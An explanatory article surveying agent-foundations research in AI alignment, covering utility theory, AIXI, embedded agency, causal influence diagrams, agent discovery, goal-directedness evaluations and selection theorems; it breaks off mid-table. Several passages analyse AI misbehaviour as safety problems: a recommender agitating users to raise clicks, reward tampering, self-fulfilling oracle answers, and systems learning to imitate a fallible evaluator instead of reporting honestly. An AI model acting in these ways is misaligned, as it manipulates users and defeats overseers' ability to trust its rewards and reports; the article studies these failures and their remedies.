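# Proposed unifying frameworks for the theory of agents in AI alignment

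## What a theory of agents is and what it would mean to unify one

A theory of agents is a mathematical account of systems that steer the world toward certain outcomes. It describes what such systems have in common, what they can achieve, and how an observer could recognize one. Economics, cybernetics, biology and robotics each have models of this kind, which *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend for them, call the subject agent foundations. It has no common theory, only separate bodies of definitions and theorems and several proposals for a framework that would unify them.

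### Why alignment researchers want one

The case for theory starts from the worry that good test results cannot by themselves justify trusting a system smarter than its makers. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues this on the grounds that such a system may find solutions nobody thought to rule out. It gives the example of an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced that design.

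Soares and Fallenstein wanted a precise statement of the problem that an intelligent system solves, and then a reason to believe that a particular system solves it. The reason has to wait until someone builds the system, but work on the statement can begin earlier. They use chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. Nobody can build the whole tree, but it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut without the idea of the full search. Alex Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, cites Newton's *Principia* for motion and the Church-Turing thesis for computing as similar precedents. The thesis equates what a person can work out by following rules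 with what a simple idealized machine can compute.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares argued that the first AI system able to overpower humanity will test its designers' theory of minds under conditions that no laboratory can reproduce, and that new theories seldom survive such tests. Newtonian mechanics, despite its enormous record of correct predictions, would misdirect a spacecraft near the speed of light. On this view, it is dangerous to have no theory, but a new theory can't be trusted very far either. Soares recommended that people stop building such systems and look for another route.

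### From one institute to several programs

Agent foundations began as the program of one nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI dates its focus on the subject from 2013. In December 2014 it published Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on topics from decision theory to corrigibility (getting an AI system to accept correction). MIRI renamed the agenda "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then recast most of the open problems as aspects of one difficulty, that an agent is part of the world it acts on.

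By then MIRI had moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research, and in 2024 it moved again, to policy and public communication. It wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it had grown increasingly pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its Agent Foundations team during this change.

Several research programs are working on theories of agents, each with its own definitions and its own list of what to prove next. Much of this research appears on the web forum LessWrong, whose *Agent Foundations* index includes posts by Vanessa Kosoy on a theory of learning (2021), John Wentworth on the internal structure of agents (2022), and Altair on a formal version of Wentworth's question (2024). Causal influence diagrams came from researchers at DeepMind. The newest program, AIXI Labs, announced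 itself in July 2026 and takes its name from an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. The people involved do meet, and Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) announced a third conference, for about 35 people, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026.

### The basic vocabulary

Most of these programs draw on the same older mathematics. A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. For example, a controller for a greenhouse heater might check once an hour whether the greenhouse is cold or warm and follow the policy "heat when cold, wait when warm". The definition makes no assumption about what carries out the rule, so a lookup table, a neural network and a gardener with a switch could all follow the same policy. The environment is another rule, often a probabilistic one, that maps the history so far and the latest action to the next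 observation.

A Markov decision process is an environment in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and each step yields a number called the reward. Suppose that heating a cold greenhouse for an hour makes it warm with probability 0.9, and heating a warm one always keeps it warm. Without heating, a cold greenhouse stays cold, and a warm one stays warm with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for each hour that ends warm, minus 0.2 for each hour of heating. In the long run, always heating the greenhouse averages 0.8 per hour, and heating only when it is cold averages about 0.57.

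Regret is the difference between the reward a policy collects and the reward the best policy for the true environment would have collected. Always heating is the best policy here, so the rule that heats less has a regret of about 23 over a hundred hours when it starts from cold. Regret matters most when the system does not know its environment in advance. A controller that has to learn how strong its heater is will lose some reward while it learns, and learning theorists ask whether the loss per hour shrinks toward zero as it gains experience.

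A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and expected utility is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. A grower who assigns 10 to a full harvest, 7 to half a harvest and 0 to none should choose a guaranteed half harvest over an even chance of a full harvest or none, because the gamble's expected utility is only 5. If the grower assigned 4 to half a harvest instead, the gamble would be the better choice.

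Why should anyone's preferences fit such numbers? In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions on preferences between gambles, now known as the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms:

- Completeness. Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
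- Continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence. For any gamble C and any probability p above zero, the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C".

They proved that preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

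Independence is the axiom that people most often reject. Suppose a parent has one sweet and two children. The parent does not mind which child gets the sweet but would much rather toss a coin than pick. Independence implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is exactly as good as either one, so the parent violates the axiom. People still disagree about whether the parent is making a mistake or the axiom is flawed.

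The theorem concerns only choices. *Ideal agent*, a page from Dovetail, the research group Altair writes for, notes that the theorem covers a collection of independent choices and does not describe behavior over time. The page also notes that the theorem leaves open whether anything inside the system computes utilities. Alignment researchers call results of this kind coherence theorems.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, combines maximizing expected reward with learning. It starts with every program that could model the environment by reading actions and printing observations and rewards, and discards those whose output conflicts with what has happened so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI then uses these weights to average the total future reward of each possible plan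 over the remaining programs, and takes the first action of the best plan. No computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs to average over and no algorithm can tell in general which of them will ever print anything. In AIXI, reward is also a fixed part of what the agent observes. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removes this restriction by extending the model to more general utility functions.

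AIXI depends on a Cartesian boundary, the assumption that agent and environment are separate and exchange only actions and observations. Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to show what this assumption leaves out. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy plays real life. She is smaller than the world she is trying to model and made of the same stuff, and her choice is itself a fact about that world. In the greenhouse, a controller on the far side of a wire is in Alexei's position, while one on the bench is in Emmy's, because damp can corrode its circuits and its own warmth changes the thermometer reading.

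Embedded agents pose a conceptual problem as well as an engineering one. An embedded agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill may know its own workings well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. It then can't use ordinary conditional probability to compute the expected utility of taking the $5, because it would have to divide by the probability that it takes the $5, which is zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a logic-based agent that takes the $5 because it has a valid proof that the $10 would bring it nothing. The proof is valid because the agent does take the $5, so the premise "I take the $10" is false, and a false premise implies anything.

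Researchers have tried to rebuild AIXI for Emmy's situation. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the agent assigns probabilities to whole universes that include its own behavior, and learns to predict itself along with everything else. The account of how such agents behave assumes that they give some probability to the true universe. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a small agent in a large world can do this.

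### What "preparadigmatic" means

Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), used "paradigm" for the theories, methods and model solutions that a scientific community takes for granted. *Paradigms and theory choice in AI* summarizes the function of a paradigm as supplying puzzles and the tools for solving them. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools argue over fundamentals and each writer starts from the beginning. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton.

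By that standard, "pre-paradigmatic" describes agent foundations fairly well. According to Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, researchers share a rough cluster of problems but no agreed concepts, theories or methods. Altair writes in *About this wiki* that there are very few statements about the field that most of its researchers would accept unmodified. People also use the term out of habit, and a contributor to *Conversation about paradigms* remarked that most people who apply it to alignment do not seem to have read Kuhn.

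Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI, disputes the label. In *"We are confused about agency"* (2026), Wyeth argues that decision theory, game theory, learning theory and economics already share powerful concepts, and that agency may simply be complicated, as life is. A commenter replied that the field does have a paradigm, expected utility maximization, and that its anomalies are clues to a better one. Both accept that expected utility works as a model in some cases, which for Wyeth means ideal agents in particular, and both think it describes agents with limited computing power poorly. They disagree about whether a clean theory of limited agents exists. Wyeth sees no reason to expect one and thinks different aspects of agency may need different models.

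If a paradigm arrives, Altair expects researchers to accept it more because they recognize it as right than because its predictions succeed. In a 2024 dialogue with the blogger Elizabeth, Altair gives the example of Alan Turing's definition of a computing machine. Mathematicians had several rival definitions of a procedure that can be carried out. They found Turing's convincing when they read it, and within a few years they had proved that the others were equivalent to it or weaker.

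### Four kinds of unity

"Unifying framework" can mean a shared language, a shared method, a shared central problem, or a single theory from which other results follow. A proposal can provide one of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

A shared language lets people state results from different research programs in the same terms. It makes no claims of its own, so it can be useless but not false. People can test it by translating two results that separate groups stated in their own vocabularies and seeing whether the comparison settles anything that was unclear before. Information theory passes this test easily, because after Shannon's 1948 paper engineers could measure the information in a telegraph message, a telephone call and a television picture in one unit, the bit, and calculate whether a given line could carry a given signal.

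The test of a method is whether someone who did not invent it can apply it to a new case and get a result the inventor did not have. In 1824 Sadi Carnot found the limit on the efficiency of steam engines by imagining an engine that runs in a reversible cycle. Any more efficient engine, coupled to this one running in reverse, would produce work from nothing. Carnot had no theory of radiation, but sixty years later Ludwig Boltzmann imagined the engine's cylinder filled with radiation instead of steam, and derived the law that the energy of radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature.

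A field can also be unified by a shared problem, even without agreement on how to solve it. Its researchers need to agree on what would count as progress and have some sign that progress on the problem helps elsewhere. Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate below which nearly error-free communication is possible, but the proof supplied no practical code. Coding theorists spent the next half century approaching that capacity with very different techniques, and they could all measure how far any code fell short of it. *Embedded Agency* claims this kind of unity for its four research areas, which Demski and Garrabrant call subproblems of "the same unified concept". Agreement on what would count as progress is harder to find. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* acknowledges that its problems lack well-defined success criteria, and that part of the task is to find definitions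 that people will accept.

The most ambitious proposal is a single theory. Results that people first reached separately should follow as theorems from a few stated premises, and the older theories should reappear as limiting cases. For example, the two main laws of thermodynamics imply that no engine working between 500 and 300 kelvin can turn more than 40 percent of its heat into work. The same laws also determine how the melting point of ice shifts under pressure. In the dialogue with Altair, Elizabeth defines a paradigm this way, as one solution to problems that people had believed were separate, such as Newton's solution for the falling apple and the orbit of the moon.

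It is also where the doubts are most serious. Wyeth's critic argued that a proper theory of limited agents must become the theory of ideal agents as the limits are relaxed. Wyeth agreed, but pointed out that this only describes what such a theory would look like if there were one. A commenter on Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) made a related objection to the comparison with Turing. Computation may be unusual among intuitive concepts in having a neat formal definition, the commenter argued, and people who cite it overlook the many concepts that no one has managed to define this way. Neither argument counts against a shared language or method, which can be useful even if agency turns out to have no neat definition.

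### The five candidates

Causal influence diagrams offer a shared language. They are causal graphs in which some nodes stand for an agent's decisions and some for its utilities. Wentworth's selection theorems offer a method, which is to prove what kinds of internal design will be favored by evolution, training or market competition across a broad class of environments. The agent structure problem poses a central question, which is when success in many different environments implies that a system contains a model of the world, a planner and a representation of values. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is the one full attempt at a single theory. It aims to build a mathematics of agents out of learning theory and then use that mathematics to derive an alignment method. Garrabrant's geometric rationality is a single theory on a smaller scale. It gives up the independence axiom, averages by multiplying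 where expected utility averages by adding, and recovers known rules for betting and bargaining from that one change.

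## Causal influence diagrams as a shared language

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable's value is a function of the variables that point to it, plus random noise. In a greenhouse, for example, the heater affects the temperature, and the temperature affects the thermometer reading.

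An intervention sets a variable from outside. To work out its effects, one replaces that variable's function with the chosen value and keeps every other function the same. Holding a match under the thermometer raises the reading without warming the greenhouse, although reading and temperature normally rise together. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built the standard theory of causality around this difference between observing a value and setting it.

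A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with an agent marked on it. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, are the variables that the agent sets. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, hold the numbers whose expected sum the agent maximizes, and no arrows leave them. The remaining variables are chance nodes, drawn as circles. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the source variable's value when it decides. A decision node has no function determining its value until someone supplies a policy. The diagram then becomes an ordinary causal model, and one can compute the effect of any intervention.

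Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict how a machine learning system will behave if its training succeeds. It also requires the arrows to show the full causal structure of the environment, which older versions of the diagrams did not require. An appendix gives pairs of diagrams that agree on every probability under every policy, but only the fully causal diagram in each pair gets the incentives right.

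### The content recommender

Their main safety example is a system that chooses posts to show to a user. The diagram has five nodes:

- Original user opinions, a chance node.
- A model of those opinions, a chance node with an arrow from the original opinions.
- Posts to show, the decision node, with an information link from the model.
- Influenced user opinions, a chance node with arrows from the original opinions and from the posts.
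- Clicks, the utility node, with arrows from the posts and from the influenced opinions.

The designers want the system to match posts to the user's interests without pushing the user toward opinions that make clicks easier to get. But the diagram has two routes from posts to clicks, a direct one and one through the influenced opinions, and a policy that maximizes clicks will use whichever routes yield more clicks.

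As a hypothetical example, suppose the system can show a calm post or an angry one, and an angry post leaves the user agitated. A calm user clicks on a calm post 30 percent of the time and on an angry post 20 percent of the time. An agitated user clicks on an angry post 60 percent of the time. The best policy is to show the angry post, which earns 0.6 clicks on average. If the user saw the angry post but stayed as calm as a calm post would have left them, expected clicks would drop to 0.2, so most of the system's success comes from changing the user.

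Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. X_d is the value X would have had if the decision had been d, and U_{X_d} is the utility that results when only X changes in this way. An instrumental control incentive on X exists if, for every optimal policy, E[U_{X_d}] differs from E[U] when both are conditioned on what the agent observes.

Their remedy is to change the objective so that the system is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user. The utility node now has arrows from the posts and from the model of original opinions, but none from the influenced opinions, so the system no longer increases its reward by changing the user's opinions. With the numbers above, the predicted click rates are 0.3 for the calm post and 0.2 for the angry one, so the best policy shows the calm post.

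Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it alone. This works only if the prediction concerns the original user and leaves out the effect of earlier posts. The arrow from posts to influenced opinions stays in the diagram, so the redesigned system may still change people's opinions as a side effect. The definition excludes such side effects by design.

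### The four incentive criteria

The instrumental control incentive is one of four concepts that an analyst can check by looking at the arrows. Some of the checks use d-separation, a rule for deciding whether learning X could reveal anything about Y once certain other variables are known. X and Y are d-separated if no path between them carries information. A path carries no information if it contains a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) whose middle variable, B, is known. Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), the path carries information only if B, or something that B affects, is known. For example, a broken heater and an open door are unrelated faults, but once the gardener knows that the greenhouse is cold, finding that the heater works makes an open door more likely.

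An observation is requisite if it is not d-separated from the utilities that the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives what Everitt and colleagues call the minimal reduction of the diagram.

| Concept | Meaning | What the graph must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could earn more by knowing X before it decides | X is not downstream of the decision, and would be a requisite observation if it had a link to the decision |
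| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision | A directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction |
| Value of control | The agent could earn more if it also chose the function that determines X | A directed path from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's decision affects its utility by way of X | A directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X |

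In the original recommender, every node except the decision can have value of control. The system would gain from choosing the user's original opinions but cannot do so. Only clicks and influenced opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so only they can have an instrumental control incentive.

A fairness example shows that a response incentive can occur without value of information, and vice versa. A university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the assumed diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects grades, while gender affects none of these. The diagram therefore allows a response incentive on race, which would mean that every optimal predictor changes some predictions when race changes. It allows no value of information for race, because the school is already an input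 to the predictor and race affects grades only through the school. If the university removes the school from the inputs, the response incentive disappears, and adding race as an input could improve the predictions.

Everitt and colleagues proved that all four criteria are sound and complete. A criterion is sound if the incentive is absent from every model whose graph lacks the pattern, whatever the model's functions and probabilities. It is complete if, for every graph that contains the pattern, at least one choice of functions and probabilities produces the incentive, so no sound test based on the graph alone can rule out more incentives. An analyst can therefore use the graph to rule out an incentive or show that one is possible, but not to show that it exists or how strong it is. If agitated users clicked exactly as calm ones do, the original recommender's graph would still contain the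 pattern, but the recommender would have no incentive to agitate anyone.

The proofs cover diagrams with a single decision. This is enough for supervised learning, and for a Markov decision process if the one decision is the choice of the whole policy. The definitions also concern optimal policies, so they describe the behavior that training rewards and may not describe what a half-trained system does. The analyst also has to know which arrows to draw. Everitt and colleagues reply that many arrows follow from the design, since the designers decide what the system observes and gets rewarded for. They concede that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in the diagrams.

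### Redrawing the safety proposals

A shared language should be able to express existing designs for safe AI, and Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) tried translating the best-known ones into causal influence diagrams in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*.

The basic causal influence diagram for reinforcement learning in a Markov decision process has a fixed reward function. In practice, a physical system computes the reward, and the agent might be able to alter that system. Adding a node for the reward function at each step reveals a path from the agent's action through the next reward function to later rewards, which is an incentive to tamper. In one known remedy, the agent simulates possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function, which removes the path.

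The comparison is most useful for reward modeling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which sound alike because in both an agent learns what a human wants. In reward modeling, a human gives feedback on the agent's behavior, and a model trained on that feedback supplies the rewards. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human and the agent act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the human knows what it depends on, so the agent has to infer this from the human's actions. Its diagram has an arrow directly from the human's preferences to the rewards, whereas in reward modeling the preferences affect the rewards only through the feedback. The agent's behavior also affects the feedback, so a reward-modeling agent could raise its later rewards by influencing the feedback without serving the human's preferences any better.

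Everitt and colleagues drew question-answering systems the same way. Suppose a system predicts that a company's stock will soon be worthless, and investors trust it enough to bankrupt the company. The prediction comes true and the system earns full reward. The diagram shows this as a path from the answer, through the state of the world, to the reward. A counterfactual oracle avoids this problem because its reward depends on how accurate its answer would have been in a world where nobody read it. The paper also covers debate, in which two systems argue and a user decides which one gets the reward, and iterated amplification, which trains a stronger system on answers that a user assembles from weaker systems' answers to easier questions.

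Reward tampering, self-fulfilling prophecies and the manipulative recommender have the same causal structure. In each, a path runs from decision to utility through something the designers wanted the system to leave alone, and each remedy cuts that path. The comparison makes the problems clearer, but it does not establish which proposal is safest.

Drawing the diagrams also left a good deal to judgment. Everitt and colleagues could merge several variables into one node or split them, and they left out a node for the reward model to keep the drawing simple. They acknowledged that problems such as limited reasoning ability and misleading inputs hardly show up in diagrams of rational agents. Eric Drexler had proposed building AI as a large collection of narrow services. Everitt and colleagues could draw each service as an agent, but the system as a whole did not naturally fit that view.

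### Finding the agent

To draw a causal influence diagram, the modeler has to know which part of the system is the agent. In 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an example in which a reasonable choice of agent leads to a seriously wrong conclusion. Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward for each action. The actor takes the action that the critic rates highest, and training pushes the critic's predictions toward the real rewards. A modeler could reasonably draw this with the critic as the only agent. The world state and the reward then do not lie on the path from the critic's output to its utility, so the criteria rule out any incentive to influence them, even though the system as a whole learns to do so.

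*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) responded with a definition that an experimenter can apply without already knowing where the agents are. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

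To make this precise, "Discovering Agents" adds a second layer to the causal graph. Each ordinary variable gets a mechanism variable, which holds the rule that determines it. In the paper's example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way on the ice. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn about the change, the two probabilities swap and the mouse starts choosing left. The graph therefore has an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way has a similar effect, so the ice's mechanism also has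 an arrow to the decision rule.

The algorithm finds such arrows by brute force. For each pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. It then separates the mouse's goal from the means to it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position is only a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing further in the model, and the mouse keeps adapting to where the cheese tends to be as long as its moves make a difference. The algorithm therefore labels getting the cheese as a utility and the mouse's move as a decision. It assigns decisions and utilities that connect in this way to the same agent.

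Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. These include that agents respond optimally to every intervention and break ties the same way each time, and that the experimenter can replace any variable's mechanism with any deterministic rule.

Under this definition, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep working the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Likewise, a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

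The algorithm finds two agents in the actor-critic system, so the single-agent criteria do not apply. If the modeler merges some of the variables, the result is a single-agent diagram that shows the expected incentive to influence state and reward.

The paper also revisited the recommender example. Designers would probably train the click-prediction model on past user data, which already reflects people's reactions to recommendations. If users' opinions responded differently to posts, the predictions would change, and so would the policy that training produces. On this reading, the system does adapt to how it influences people, and the 2021 remedy fails. The remedy holds on the reading that Everitt and colleagues probably intended, but the same diagram fits both. Kenton and colleagues concluded that analysts can rely on the incentive criteria only when no mechanism except a decision rule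 depends on other mechanisms.

So there is now a test for where the agents are, but no equally good way to decide which variables matter. The algorithm starts from a list of variables, and its labels depend on that list. If the modeler leaves out a utility, the algorithm labels that utility's causes as utilities. The later *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) adds the qualification that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The algorithm also fails on some systems of interest. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, it merges the human and the robot into one agent because they share a utility.

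It is also hard to imagine running all of these experiments on a large deployed system. But Tom Everitt, commenting on zac_kenton's forum post introducing the paper, wrote that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts and that practical algorithms for causal inference are almost irrelevant. The post, *Discovering Agents*, describes the diagrams more ambitiously, as aiming to be "a unified theory of how design decisions create incentives".

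### Several agents at once

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents in 2003, mainly to make large games easier to solve. Their diagrams represented probabilities but not interventions. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, added interventions and called the result a causal game.

With several agents, the timing of an intervention matters. If a city announces a higher toll on a bridge, some drivers choose new routes, and others respond to the new traffic. If the toll machine starts overcharging without anyone knowing, everyone drives as before. A causal game represents the announced toll as a change to a mechanism, made before the agents choose their policies, and the faulty machine as a change to an ordinary variable, made afterwards.

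Games often have more than one Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask whether an intervention would raise an agent's payoff in every equilibrium. They also show that a causal game often splits into more self-contained subgames than the usual game tree does, which helps rule out threats that no rational agent would carry out. A follow-up, *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), applies the models to taxes, reward schemes and the advantage an agent gains by committing to a policy before the game begins.

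### Measuring goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* sorts systems into agents and non-agents. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They start with a causal graph, mark one variable as a possible decision and another as a possible target, and measure how well they can predict behavior by assuming that the decision serves the target.

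Suppose a mouse heads toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. For each possible success rate, the method finds the most random policy that achieves it, then picks the policy that best predicts the mouse's moves. Here, that policy also heads toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, under this policy and ln 0.5, or about −0.69, under a coin flip. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. In a small simulated grid, the measure fell as MacDermott and colleagues made a policy more random. With respect to the true reward, it also fell when they made the goal easier to reach, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

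This result also depends on the choice of variables. Given enough possible utility functions, any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed toward its own outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness provided by a particular set of variables.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and argue that the measure cannot distinguish these goals unless someone first defines them precisely. They also describe two mice that move at the same moment while each observes the other's move, which puts a loop in the graph. This objection is weaker, because neither mouse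 can react to a move that has not happened yet. If neither sees the other's move in advance, a causal game has a loop only between the two decision rules, and equilibrium concepts can handle that. Their objection about computation is stronger, since the computation needed to solve such games can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

The main test of goal-directedness in language models uses yet another definition. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier measures, including MacDermott and colleagues', confuse willingness with ability. They define goal-directedness as the model's average improvement over the score of random actions, divided by the improvement it would achieve if it fully used the abilities it shows on separate subtasks. For example, if random actions build a tower of 14 centimeters,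 full use of the model's abilities would build one of 17, and the model builds one of 16, its goal-directedness is two thirds.

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on stacking tasks with three to five simulated blocks. The models had to measure the blocks with a noisy instrument and could repeat a measurement any number of times. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

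The models all date from early 2025 or before, so these scores are poor evidence about current systems. They are also little evidence for the diagrams, because neither the definition nor the main experiments use the diagrams. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a language model's internal activity as well as its behavior. In a grid-navigation task, probes of that activity recovered a rough map of the model's own position and the goal, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with the map. The study concludes that behavior alone is not enough to show how an agent represents its objectives.

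### Honesty and hidden knowledge

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on the diagrams. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem informally in 2021. An AI system may know things that its developers cannot observe, and the developers want to train it to report them honestly.

Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the world as it is and another for the world as the agent believes it to be. An answer is truthful if it is correct in the first diagram, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the second. Following the group's theorems on world models, they treat an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies. An agent is robustly capable if its policy is optimal after every such change.

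Suppose developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using examples that an engineer has labeled without mistakes. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. These two rules give the same answers throughout training and differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favor some robustly capable agents over others, and the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data, the method may produce a system that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will imitate the evaluator.

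Christiano, Cotra and Xu had already described this danger, but the diagrams give exact conditions for it. The impossibility result applies to methods that judge a system only by its behavior, so a method that also uses information about the system's internal workings might avoid it.

The proof assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced system may use different ones, and that it is then unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the system's model.

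## Selection theorems as a general method

Anyone who draws a causal influence diagram has to decide beforehand which parts of the system are decisions and which are utilities. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wants to derive such facts from the process that produced the system, whether that was evolution, training or market competition. *Selection Theorems* (2021) defines a selection theorem as a result about the agent "type signatures" that selection will favor in some broad class of environments.

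Wentworth told the podcast AXRP in 2022 that this line of thought began with bacteria and stock markets. E. coli finds sugar by tracking the concentration as it swims. It keeps going if the concentration is rising, and otherwise stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions, but their equations describe only the chemistry, and they have no way to work back from the equations to a goal or a world model.

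### Type signatures

In programming, the type signature of a function specifies what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" do different things but have the same signature, since both turn a number into a number. Wentworth's type signature of an agent answers three questions:

- Representation. What are the agent's main components, and what mathematical objects describe them? A goal might be a utility function, several utility functions or something else.
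- Interfaces. What goes into and comes out of each component, and what passes between the agent and its environment?
- Embedding. How do these components correspond to the physical system, such as a cell or a network of artificial neurons?

*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) introduces the idea with an example about floor-cleaning robots. The first robot treats its current camera image as the state of the room, so anyone can fool it by holding up a photograph of a different room. The second remembers the room and moves to see around the photograph. The third outputs sentences such as "pick up mop" where its motors need commands, so it never moves. A designer who keeps only the robots that clean well will end up with the second robot's type signature, even without thinking about type signatures.

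### A money pump and a theorem

Wentworth's main example is the coherence theorems, and the simplest argument behind them is the money pump. Suppose a grower prefers a tomato seedling to a pepper, a pepper to a cucumber, and a cucumber to a tomato, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a preferred seedling. The grower starts with a tomato and pays to swap it for a cucumber, then for a pepper, then for a tomato again. The grower is back where they started but 30 cents poorer, and a trader who repeats the cycle a hundred times makes $30. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Refusing every trade dominates accepting them because the grower ends up with the same seedling and more money.

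The pump shows only that preferences should not be circular. The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, also covers choice under uncertainty. In the following example, the grower has to choose a heating plan without knowing whether there will be a frost. The numbers are utilities.

| Plan | Frost | Mild night |
|---|---|---|
| Heat all night | 8 | 4 |
| Leave the heater off | 0 | 10 |
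| Heat half the night | 3 | 6 |

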